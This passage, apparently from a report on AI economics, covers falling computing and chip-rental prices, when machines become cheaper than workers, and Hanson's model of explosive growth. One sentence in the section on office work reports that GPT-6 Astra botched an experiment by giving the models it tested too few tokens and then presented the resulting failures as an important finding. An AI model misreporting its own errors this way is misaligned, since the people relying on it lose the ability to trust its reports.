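where they first transform the score so that getting from 98% to 99% counts as a bigger step than getting from 50% to 51%. The coefficient c is then the yearly change in price for the same score. Counting the tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model can be cheap per token and expensive per question.

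Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among AI models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, prices fell only about half as fast. The estimate of software progress rests on 21 data points and is compatible with no progress.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the computing costs, and a fall in price should mostly reflect better technology. Dividing the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Suppose the total fall is sevenfold, near the middle of their range, and hardware contributes a factor of 1.5. Algorithms and hardware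 together then explain a factor of 4.5, which leaves about 1.6 for competition among the sellers of closed models. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for a little over half of the fall, and hardware and competition for a little over a fifth each.

The last part of this split, the share due to competition, is the least certain. Closed models might have become cheaper because their makers found efficiency tricks they did not publish, and the method would count those as competition. Gundlach and colleagues have one good piece of evidence for competition, which is a sudden drop in the price of mid-range closed models with no matching drop among open ones.

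The pace also depends on how hard the task is. The price of achieving the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, software contributed very little to the fall for the lowest scores. The most likely explanation is that a new ability is expensive at first, gets cheaper very fast while engineers remove the waste, and then gets cheaper only as fast as hardware does. If so, extrapolating a tenfold yearly fall over a decade would be a mistake.

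Genewein and colleagues project more cautiously that a fixed AI workload will become four times cheaper each year. They get this figure by multiplying annual hardware progress of 1.5 times by software progress of 3 times and rounding down. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Even this projection assumes that the software gains continue for ten years, while Gundlach and colleagues observed them for about a year and a half.

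The total cost of running the tests on new models, however, stayed flat or rose, and for some models the software test cost thousands of dollars. Developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. AI has therefore become cheaper only for abilities that models already had last year.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour from cloud companies, and until 2026 rents fell along with other computing costs. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market with about a hundred cloud companies competing for mostly the same customers. By December 2025, H100 rents had dropped 64%, according to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, and typical list prices ranged from about $2.40 to $3.50 an hour.

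Chip rents then began to rise. An index of rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, the investor Tunguz reported. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a large group of chips to "trying to buy drugs". Short-term B200 rents rose by another 28% between May and November, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief from December.

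Price levels are harder to establish than price trends because GPU rentals have no central exchange. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in a month, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large deals, which probably get discounts. For the B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 an hour in late November, far above the price implied by combining the spring index with Silicon Data's increase. Comparing prices within one series is therefore safer than comparing them across series.

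The rise was also uneven. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted rates of 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rate for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The increase for the newest group partly reflects a change in the mix of chips, since Blackwell chips had barely begun to ship in October 2024 and the early median must consist mostly of other products. The best chips were in short supply in 2026, but not all computation became more expensive.

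Rents can rise while chips get cheaper to make because the two prices are connected only in the long run. An owner who wants to break even on a chip must charge at least

rent per hour = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) / hours rented per year

An H100 that costs $26,000 and is rented for 7,000 hours a year needs to earn about $1.60 an hour to cover 10% interest and a 33% annual loss of value, before electricity, buildings and the rest of the server. If new chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, the break-even rent for the same performance should fall by a third a year. Rents settle at the break-even level only after suppliers have had time to respond. In any given month the number of chips is fixed, and the rent depends on what competing customers will pay. At $2.74 an hour, the H100 in this example brings in $19,000 a year, nearly three quarters of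 its purchase price.

Supply did respond. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in autumn 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. But a chip also needs memory, a building and a power connection, and a delay in any of these can delay the rest. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia presumably orders so far ahead because it expects memory to be scarce, and scarcity can raise both the cost of making chips and the rent on existing ones.

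A firm keeps renting chips until one more hour is worth no more than its price, so the rent roughly measures the value of the least valuable use that still gets a chip. During the twentieth century that value seems to have collapsed as computation became abundant. In 2026 rents for the best chips rose even though far more of them were in use, so people were finding valuable new uses faster than factories could add supply. This is encouraging evidence for an argument in which computation eventually does the work of labour.

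This evidence is not very strong, however, because AI developers pay much of the rent with investors' money and may be wrong about what the computation will earn. Short-term B200 rents rose by 28% between May and November, but TMTPost put the rise at 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts, which suggests that customers expect part of the shortage to pass.

The price of using AI models kept falling. In November 2026, the average price per token fell by 39% from the month before, and paid use rose by 79%, so total spending grew by only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Chip rents rose in the same month. Better software, thinner margins and a shift towards cheaper models could each explain why token prices fell while chip rents rose, but a monthly average is not enough to tell these causes apart. If customers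 moved to weaker models, the price of a given level of capability fell by less than 39%.

### Whether the decline can continue, and which price matters

The best reason to expect hardware prices to keep falling is that they have done so through several changes of technology. Relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then microprocessors, and AI work has moved from CPUs to GPUs and more specialised chips. This last change may be harder to repeat, which is the best reason for doubt. Part of the gain came from giving up generality, since an AI chip uses most of its area for one kind of arithmetic, often with less precise numbers, and designers can make that trade only a limited number of times. The record seems to support a forecast that prices will fall by 20% to 35% a year over the next decade, with long pauses quite possible. Software might add much more for a few years, but nobody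 has tracked its effect on prices for long enough to support a forecast.

All three prices matter at different points in the growth argument. A firm compares a worker's wage with the cost of computing the same job, which is the hourly rent multiplied by the computing time the job takes. If rents rose by half in a year while better software cut the computing time to a third, the job would cost half as much as before. The price of a fixed capability therefore determines when computation starts to replace labour, and a shortage of chips can delay that replacement but not prevent it.

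After that, the purchase price becomes more important, because it determines how many machines a given investment adds. In Hanson's growth model, computer prices halve every two years, a fall of 29% a year. This is slightly slower than the average since 1945 and the recent rate for AI chips, but much faster than the rate for CPUs since 2005. Rents matter because they are the return on that investment. If rents collapsed as the number of machines grew, owners would stop buying more, however cheap the machines became.

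None of the three prices shows when computers will be able to do jobs they cannot yet do. Falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, but new abilities have mostly appeared in larger models that need more computation. Genewein and colleagues note that much useful work may continue to require these larger models, especially where people compete. For example, a company defending its network against attackers who use the newest AI gains little from a lower price for last year's AI.

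## When computation does the work of labour

A computer can make a worker more productive, or it can do the work itself. Computation is labour-like only when it does the work well enough to replace the worker. For example, a chip is ordinary capital when it runs an accountant's spreadsheet, but the same chip is labour when it does the accounts without the accountant.

Hanson builds this difference into the production function by defining total labour as human workers plus the machines that can replace them. In the formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, ten times as much capital doubles both output and wages. But if a million machine workers join a million human ones while capital stays the same, output rises by only 62%. Twice as many workers then share labour's 70% of output, so pay per worker falls by 19%.

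### Replacement in one task can raise pay in the others

Suppose a law firm's output is the square root of (research × court work), and ten lawyers split their time evenly between the two. Output is √(5 × 5) = 5, or 0.5 per lawyer. The firm then buys machines that do as much research as 20 lawyers. All ten lawyers move to court work, and output rises to √(20 × 10) = 14.1. In a competitive market, half of the income from that output goes to each task, so each lawyer earns 0.71. That is 41% more than before, even though machines now do half of the lawyers' former work.

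Now suppose the machines become just as good at court work. The firm has the equivalent of 30 lawyers, its output is √(15 × 15) = 15, and each lawyer's pay returns to 0.5. Automating the last task adds only 6% to output but cuts pay by 29%.

Hanson gives a similar explanation for why wages have risen alongside automation. A machine substitutes for people in its own job and complements them in every other job, and so far people have had plenty of other jobs. The long record of rising wages is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly every job.

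### The switching point for a single task

A firm that can get the same work from a person or a machine will choose the cheaper one. Suppose a task takes a worker one hour and costs the employer $30, and an AI model can do it equally well by reading five million tokens and writing one million. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, the computing costs $80, so the firm keeps the worker.

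If the wage stays constant and the price of computing the task falls at a continuous rate r, the machine becomes cheaper after

years = ln(computing cost / labour cost) / r

If the price falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues project for a fixed AI workload, r is 1.39 and the switch comes after 0.7 years. Counting from December 2026, that is August 2027. If the price only halves every two years, the switch comes in late 2029. The starting gap matters as much as the rate:

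| Yearly fall in price | Machine starts 2.7 times as expensive | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (like CPUs in 2015–22) | 32 years | 227 years | 529 years |
| 29% (halving every two years) | 2.8 years | 20 years | 47 years |
| 75% (four times cheaper each year) | 0.7 years | 5 years | 12 years |

Some of the longer delays in the table may be realistic. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for twenty years cuts it about a millionfold, so automating some of these tasks must be extremely expensive at first, presumably because a firm would have to pay for a custom system to save a few minutes of work a day. General-purpose models that need little customising should lower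 that starting cost.

### Hanson's border job

Hanson extends the comparison to the whole economy by ranking all jobs by the human advantage, the number of machines it takes to match one worker. Machines do the jobs at the low end and people do the rest. In between is a border job, where both cost the same:

wage = human advantage in the border job × rental price of a machine

If the wage is $20 an hour and a machine rents for $5 an hour, the border job is the one where a worker produces as much as four machines. If the rent drops to $4 and the wage stays the same, the border moves up to the job where a worker produces as much as five.

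In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, and computer prices halve every two years. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in just four years. Two changes have to happen on the way. The wage must triple relative to the rental price of a machine, because the border job's human advantage triples. Meanwhile, workers crowd into a quarter of the jobs instead of three quarters, which cuts the wage to a third of its former level relative to output per person. Together these require

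growth in output per person × fall in computer prices = 3 × 3 = 9

Prices fall fourfold in four years, so output per person must rise 2.25-fold, or 22% a year. The wage is multiplied by 2.25/3, so it falls by a quarter even though average income more than doubles.

The example assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year, which is already a boom, so the four-year crossing is not evidence that a boom would occur. The result does not depend very much on this assumption, because the crossing takes six years with 2% growth. It depends far more on how fast computer prices fall. With 2% growth and prices falling by only 3% a year, the crossing would take 44 years.

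The threefold spread matters even more, and Hanson chose it only for illustration. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s, as Erdil (2024) describes in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*. The paradox is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Over a gap of 60 years, prices that halve every two years fall a billionfold. Part of the delay came from missing methods rather than expensive hardware, but a threefold spread still looks far too small. With 2% growth, a hundredfold spread would take 16 years to cross and a ten-millionfold spread 47 years.

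Hanson also assumes that workers can move to any remaining job, that investors can add machines instantly, and that no new kinds of job appear. If the human advantage over machines rises without limit towards the last few jobs, wages could keep rising instead of eventually falling with computer prices.

### The computation that a person's work is worth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, bases a theory of wages on the same comparison. Each type of work has a number α, the computation needed to replicate one unit of human work. The amount of that work that gets done is

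X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour and Q the computation that go into it. While nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that it eventually becomes finite for all valuable work, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the stock of computation grows without limit.

Once computers can do a job, an hour of human work is worth no more than the computation it saves:

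highest possible wage = rental price of computation × computation needed to replicate the work

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 at its peak and rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, it would take 10 to 1,000 of these chips, and their rental price would cap wages at between $27 and $2,740 an hour. The low figure is an ordinary wage in a rich country, and almost nobody earns the high one. Real jobs may need much less computation than a brain performs, or more if the methods are inefficient.

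Better methods lower α, and can do so quickly. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy. People might keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, because computation is more valuable elsewhere. The cap on pay applies to that work too, since firms would automate it if pay rose any higher. Once machines do all the essential work, total output grows as fast as the stock of computation, so if that stock doubled every year, the economy would too. Restrepo takes the growth of computation as given, but Thompson and colleagues object that the cost of producing the chips could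 slow the transition.

With wages capped and output growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though not necessarily soon. Restrepo puts the capacity of all today's computers at 10^21 operations a second. Four billion workers, at 10^16 operations a second each, have 40,000 times that capacity. If the stock of computation doubled every year, it would take 15 years to match the workers, and labour could still receive up to half of all income at that point.

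In the long run, wages can fall almost as fast as computer prices in Hanson's model, while in Restrepo's they settle at a constant level. They settle because Restrepo assumes that computation and labour are the only scarce inputs, so an extra chip adds as much output in a huge economy as in a small one. Thompson and colleagues doubt this assumption because other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, could remain scarce. Each extra chip would then add less output than the one before, and the cap on wages would keep falling.

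Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse off than before automation began. If they did, some of them could form a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's economy is already partly automated, so the comparison should start from there. Both can be right. In the law firm example, pay is 0.5 before any automation, 0.71 partway through, and 0.5 again after full automation.

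How suddenly pay falls depends on what was holding automation back. If computation was scarce, machines take over each worker's least demanding tasks first, and wages change gradually. If no one knew how to automate the last human task, pay for that task can drop as soon as someone discovers a method.

### Physical work

Restrepo assumes that computers can operate whatever machinery a physical task requires. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that physical tasks may need far more computation than mental ones, or that no amount of computation may be enough. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which can choose a winning move more easily than it can move the piece. Bara estimates that reasoning tasks take 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second and that skilled movement takes 10^15 to 10^18.

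Bara's numerical example has one mental and one physical task, each making up half of the economy. An hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work, and the stock of computation grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

The 92-year figure is not a usable forecast. The example starts with 10^22 operations a year, but Bara's introduction gives roughly that number as the world's AI capacity per second, or about 3 × 10^29 a year. With the larger figure, machines could take over the physical task in about six years. However, the example also includes only enough work for half a million full-time workers. With a billion physical workers and the larger stock of computation, the takeover would take 44 years, or 13 if computation doubles every year.

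If some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any computing cost, workers keep a constant share of income, half in this example. Such a permanent limit is hard to defend, because human brains and bodies already do the work using little energy. The robot's body is the more plausible obstacle, because replacing a physical worker takes motors, hands and sensors as well as chips. The record of computing prices gives no reason to expect the other parts to get cheaper as fast as chips.

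### Office work in late 2026

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its employees' work by giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

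In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call a score of 65% "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of this work. Some errors were also hard to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

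Newer models did not pass either. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The trial covers one small research organisation with demanding standards, and the models got one attempt without help, while employees usually get feedback and a second try. But that is still a reasonable test of whether a model can replace a worker rather than assist one.

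Supervision changes the switching point. If a person checks every result and redoes the bad ones from scratch, automation saves money only when

computing cost < labour cost × (1 − c − f)

where c is the time spent checking, as a share of the time the task takes a person, and f is the share of results that fail. In the earlier example, the worker cost $30 and the machine $80. Suppose that checking takes 20 minutes and 30% of the results fail. Checking costs $10 and redoing the failures costs $9 on average, which leaves $11 for computing. With prices falling fourfold each year, the switch moves from August 2027 to the spring of 2028. If checking takes 45 minutes, the machine does not save money even when computation is free.

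This is why small improvements in quality can matter more than large price cuts. A model whose work needs checking assists the person who checks it. Once the model is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking, it takes over the whole task. This has already happened at Epoch AI with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually got these right on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the trial, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

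For other work, price is the obstacle. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. Both of Restrepo's constraints therefore seem to apply at once, with scarce computation limiting some tasks and missing abilities limiting others.

### Robots in homes and factories

Robots are improving in unfamiliar places but are not yet reliable there. The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes that were new to them, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The difference came from training data, which suggests that a lack of computation was not the main obstacle.

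Factories are easier for robots because a robot can repeat one task in one place. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. The garment-robot company Aitu says its machines, when handling one type of product and fabric, separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time. They still cannot run a whole production line without people.

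Most humanoids are also slow, including those in car factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Aitu's chief executive put its robots at 20% to 30% of a worker's efficiency in a June report by the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻, *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). The robots could do only simple loading and unloading, and they needed different hands for different steps.

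A slow robot can still be worth buying if it is cheap and works at night. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed, 24 hours a day, does three quarters of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. Aitu estimated in July that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If both figures are for the same machine, the robot must cost little more than a year of a garment worker's pay, ignoring electricity, repairs and supervision. Some physical work would then already be close to Hanson's border, much sooner than Bara's example implies.

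The number of robots is still tiny. Xinhua reports that a Chinese government programme aims to be able to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Working around the clock at a quarter of human speed, 10,000 robots would do the work of about 7,500 people, while the world's garment industry alone employs more than 100 million.

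## From falling computer prices to faster growth: Hanson's equation

Hanson used an equation short enough to work out by hand to estimate how much faster the economy would grow if machines became cheap and capable enough to replace most workers. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a mailing-list post announcing the first version of his paper, Hanson (1998) reported that growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more" while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The paper is usually dated 2001. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites it as a reason to find explosive growth plausible.

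The equation is

g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth rate of output, a is the rate of general technical progress, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. All four are continuous rates. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on labour (α), computers (γ) and all other capital (β).

### Deriving the equation

Hanson starts from a production function with three inputs:

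Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including education and training, and A is the general level of technology. Software belongs in M if its price falls like that of hardware, and in K otherwise. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and the earlier formula with exponents 0.3 and 0.7 is another example. Restrepo's α, the computation needed to replicate human work, is a different quantity.

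Each input adds its own growth rate times its exponent to the growth of output:

g = a + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K) + γ × (growth of M)

As long as people do all the labour, L grows at the rate n. The growth of K and M depends on investors, who keep buying capital until one more unit earns only i, the interest rate they demand. For ordinary capital this means βY/K = i. If i is constant, Y/K must be constant too, so K grows at the same rate as output.

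A computer must also earn back the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper, like the H100 in the earlier break-even example. In continuous form, the condition is

γY/M = (i + p) × P

where P is the price of a computer. The right-hand side falls at the rate p, so M must grow at the rate g + p. In other words, spending on computers keeps pace with output, and each dollar buys more computers every year.

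Putting these growth rates into the equation for output gives

g = a + α·n + β·g + γ·(g + p)

and collecting the terms in g gives the equation at the start of this section. The top line contains everything that pushes growth from outside. Dividing by 1 − β − γ adds the effect of investment, since extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output.

Hanson then counts machine workers as part of L. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls them artificial labour, because people can accumulate and own them like capital. The wage rises with the economy, while the rental price of a machine, (i + p) × P, falls. Firms start buying machine workers in large numbers once the two meet.

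Machines soon make up almost the whole labour force, so labour now grows at g + p instead of n. Output growth becomes

g = a + α·(g + p) + β·g + γ·(g + p)

which gives

g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

This is the original equation with human labour's exponent set to zero and its old value added to γ.

### From 16 years to 18 months

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, so p is 0.693/2 = 0.347. Before machines replace workers, growth is

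g = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 0.043

and afterwards it is

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 0.45

The economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. The inputs contribute to growth as follows, in percentage points:

| Source of growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
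| Human labour | 0.4 | 0 |
| Other capital | 2.2 | 22.5 |
| Computers and machine workers | 0.8 | 21.5 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 4.3 | 45.0 |

The growth rate rises about tenfold for two reasons. The equation's numerator becomes five times as large, because falling computer prices now apply to 27% of the economy instead of 2%. The effect of investment also doubles, because investment can now buy labour.

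Half of the new growth comes from ordinary capital. Cheaper chips start the boom, but the stock of factories, power stations and buildings must double every 18 months to sustain it.

The result depends little on the starting growth rate. The world economy now grows by 3% a year, not 4.3%, and its population by about 1%. To match these figures, general technical progress must be about 0.5% a year. Growth after the switch is then 43% a year, and the economy doubles every 19 months.

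The share of work that stays human matters much more. Hanson considers that people may pay for some services only if a person provides them. If labour with an exponent of 0.05 stays human and machines take over the other 0.20, output grows 31% a year and doubles every 27 months. If machines take over only half of human work, measured by pay, output grows about 17% a year and doubles every four years. In this model, machines must take over about 70% of human work before growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

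The equation does not give a date for the switch. Hanson defended such high growth rates by citing his historical extrapolation, whose median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, so the argument now depends only on the mechanism.

### How much depends on the price decline

The equation makes it easy to try other rates. This table changes only p:

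| Yearly fall in computer prices | p | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 3% (CPUs, 2015–22) | 0.03 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9 years |
| 17% (GPUs, 2015–22) | 0.19 | 3.6% | 26% | 2.6 years |
| 29% (Hanson) | 0.35 | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 33% (AI chips, 2023–25) | 0.40 | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |
| 80% (five times cheaper each year) | 1.61 | 9.6% | 193% | 4 months |

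If computer prices stopped falling just as machines replaced workers, growth would stay at 4.3%. If prices had never fallen, growth would start at 2.9% and rise to 4.3%. In this version of the model, replacing workers therefore causes a boom only if the machines also keep getting cheaper.

Explosive growth requires the price of computing to fall by at least about 17% a year, which is the rate for GPUs between 2015 and 2022. The price has fallen much faster for the AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, and much more slowly for ordinary processors since 2015. If prices fall by 20% to 35% a year over the next decade, as the historical record suggests, the economy would double every 15 to 27 months once machines had replaced labour.

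The last row uses the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for how fast the price of reaching a given test score fell, over a period of only about a year and a half. Running the best models meanwhile became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The row is not a forecast, because a steady value of p in the equation means the whole cost of replacing a worker keeps falling at that rate, including the cost of any work that needs the newest model or a robot body.

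The "before" column gives another reason for doubt. If all computers were getting five times cheaper every year, the world economy should already be growing by nearly 10% a year. After the switch, ordinary capital would have to grow about sevenfold every year. An economy with 100 power stations would need about 700 a year later and 4,800 the year after that, and better software cannot build power stations.

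### Depreciation, delays and saving

Hanson assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready the moment someone pays for them. Both assumptions are false, but correcting them does not change the steady growth rate. If machines wear out at a constant rate d, their owners must earn a rent of (i + p + d) × P instead of (i + p) × P. This rent is higher but still falls at the rate p, so the growth equation stays the same. A fixed delay between paying for a machine and receiving it has a similar effect. In both cases the economy has fewer machines and less output at every date.

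This works only if producers can expand at the required speed. The stock of machine workers grows at g + p, a continuous rate of 80% a year, so it doubles about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, cite an estimate that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. But chips are still a small part of the economy, and power stations and buildings, which may take years to build, have not expanded at a comparable rate.

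A bigger difficulty is that the interest rate, which Hanson needs to be constant during steady growth, cannot be the same before and after the switch to faster growth. At an interest rate of 5%, investors would want ordinary capital worth ten times yearly output. To make that stock grow by 45% a year, they would have to invest four and a half times what the economy produces.

The interest rate must therefore rise a great deal. If it settles at 48%, a little above the growth rate, the economy has to invest about 73% of its output. If investors demand 93%, the economy holds less capital and has to invest about 41%. Erdil and Besiroglu treat a saving rate of 20% as normal for Western countries, so people would have to save two to four times as large a share of their income as they do now. This is possible, because income would move from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger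 share of it, as Trammell and Korinek note. But Hanson assumes the necessary saving without explaining where it would come from.

### When doubling every input doubles output

The exponents in Hanson's example add up to 0.77. Doubling labour, computers and all other capital therefore raises output by only 71%. He chose such strong diminishing returns because steady growth is impossible without them, though he acknowledged that growth theory often favours constant or even increasing returns.

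The next table scales up all three exponents by the same factor and lowers general technical progress to keep growth before the switch at 4.3%. Hanson calculated the second row himself and reported a doubling time of less than six months.

| Sum of the exponents | Extra output from doubling all inputs | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 71% | 45% | 18 months |
| 0.92 | 90% | 152% | 5.5 months |
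| 0.95 | 93% | 235% | 3.5 months |
| 0.99 | 99% | about 1,200% | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 100% | no steady rate | – |

With constant returns, the bottom line of the equation, 1 − α − β − γ, is zero. Going back one step shows what has gone wrong. The terms in g cancel, leaving

0 = a + (α + γ)·p

which cannot be true if technology is improving or computers are getting cheaper. No constant growth rate satisfies the model's assumptions.

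If investment can expand every input, growth keeps accelerating. Nothing holds down the return on investment, and each fall in the price of machines raises it further, so the interest rate has to keep rising. If people invest a fixed share of output and computer prices halve every two years, the growth rate itself eventually doubles about every six years. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion by removing land from their version of Hanson's model. Output stays finite at every date, but its growth rate rises without limit. They also show that people are unlikely to stop this by saving less, because higher returns give them more reason to postpone consumption.

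The missing 0.23 in Hanson's exponents must represent inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land. That is a lot. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5% and see no clear sign that it is rising. In their own version with a fixed input, growth is

g = a / (1 − share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate)

That share is about 33% before automation, when it is the capital share, and 95% afterwards. If growth starts at 2%, it rises to 27% even though machines never get cheaper relative to other goods. So the first row of the price table, where growth barely changes, depends on Hanson's strong diminishing returns. If returns diminish less strongly, ordinary technical progress can be enough to make growth much faster.

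Hanson was therefore right to call his choice conservative on this point. But raising returns to scale from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the doubling time from months to weeks, and nobody can measure returns to scale that precisely, least of all for an economy run by machines. The equation gives good reason to think that growth could become much faster, but we can't reliably use it to predict whether output would then double every two years or every two months.

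Erdil and Besiroglu avoid falling prices altogether. In their model returns are constant, and neither technology nor the price of chips ever improves. Growth then depends on how many machine workers a given investment buys, and it exceeds 30% a year if

cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. At 2023 hardware prices, a machine with a brain's computing power would cost about $15,000 if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of 20% is then enough. Delays of a few years in building the machines reduce growth only slightly. But at 10^16 operations a second, the low end of Restrepo's range, a machine worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Falling prices would later close the gap, so in practice this model needs them too.

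### Learning by doing

The model so far assumes that technology improves at fixed rates, however large the economy becomes. In a variant, Hanson lets technology improve with experience. General technology rises with total output to date, raised to the power φ, and the price of computers falls with people's accumulated experience in using them, raised to the power ψ.

In steady growth, cumulative totals grow as fast as current ones. This means that a = φ·g and p = ψ·(g + p), or p = g·ψ/(1 − ψ). (The paper prints p = ψ·g here, but its final equation follows from the correct version.) Substituting both into the growth equation gives

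g = α·n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Population growth is now the only driver of economic growth from outside the model. With φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, the equation reproduces the baseline in which the economy doubles every 16 years and computer prices halve every two.

This version is extremely sensitive to labour's exponent. If machines take over enough work to lower the exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. With fixed rates of progress, the same change shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. If machines replace 4% of human work, the exponent drops to 0.24, the equation's denominator becomes negative, and no steady growth rate exists.

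The 13-month figure depends on rounding, and the values of φ and ψ printed in the paper give an answer closer to 15 months. The figure also assumes that experience explains the whole fall in computer prices, so that each doubling of cumulative use cuts the price by 46%. If the effect of experience were weaker, with ψ = 0.5, each doubling would cut the price by 29%, and other causes would have to explain the rest of the fall. Machines could then take over about 46% of human work before steady growth became impossible.

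Hanson sensibly kept to fixed rates of progress in the rest of the paper so that readers would not blame a peculiar model for the dramatic results. The variant shows that feedback from output to technology could make growth far faster than 45%, but its 4% tipping point is not a credible estimate.

### Falling wages and rising capital income

Once people and machines compete for the same work, the wage equals the rental price of a machine:

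wage = (i + p) × P

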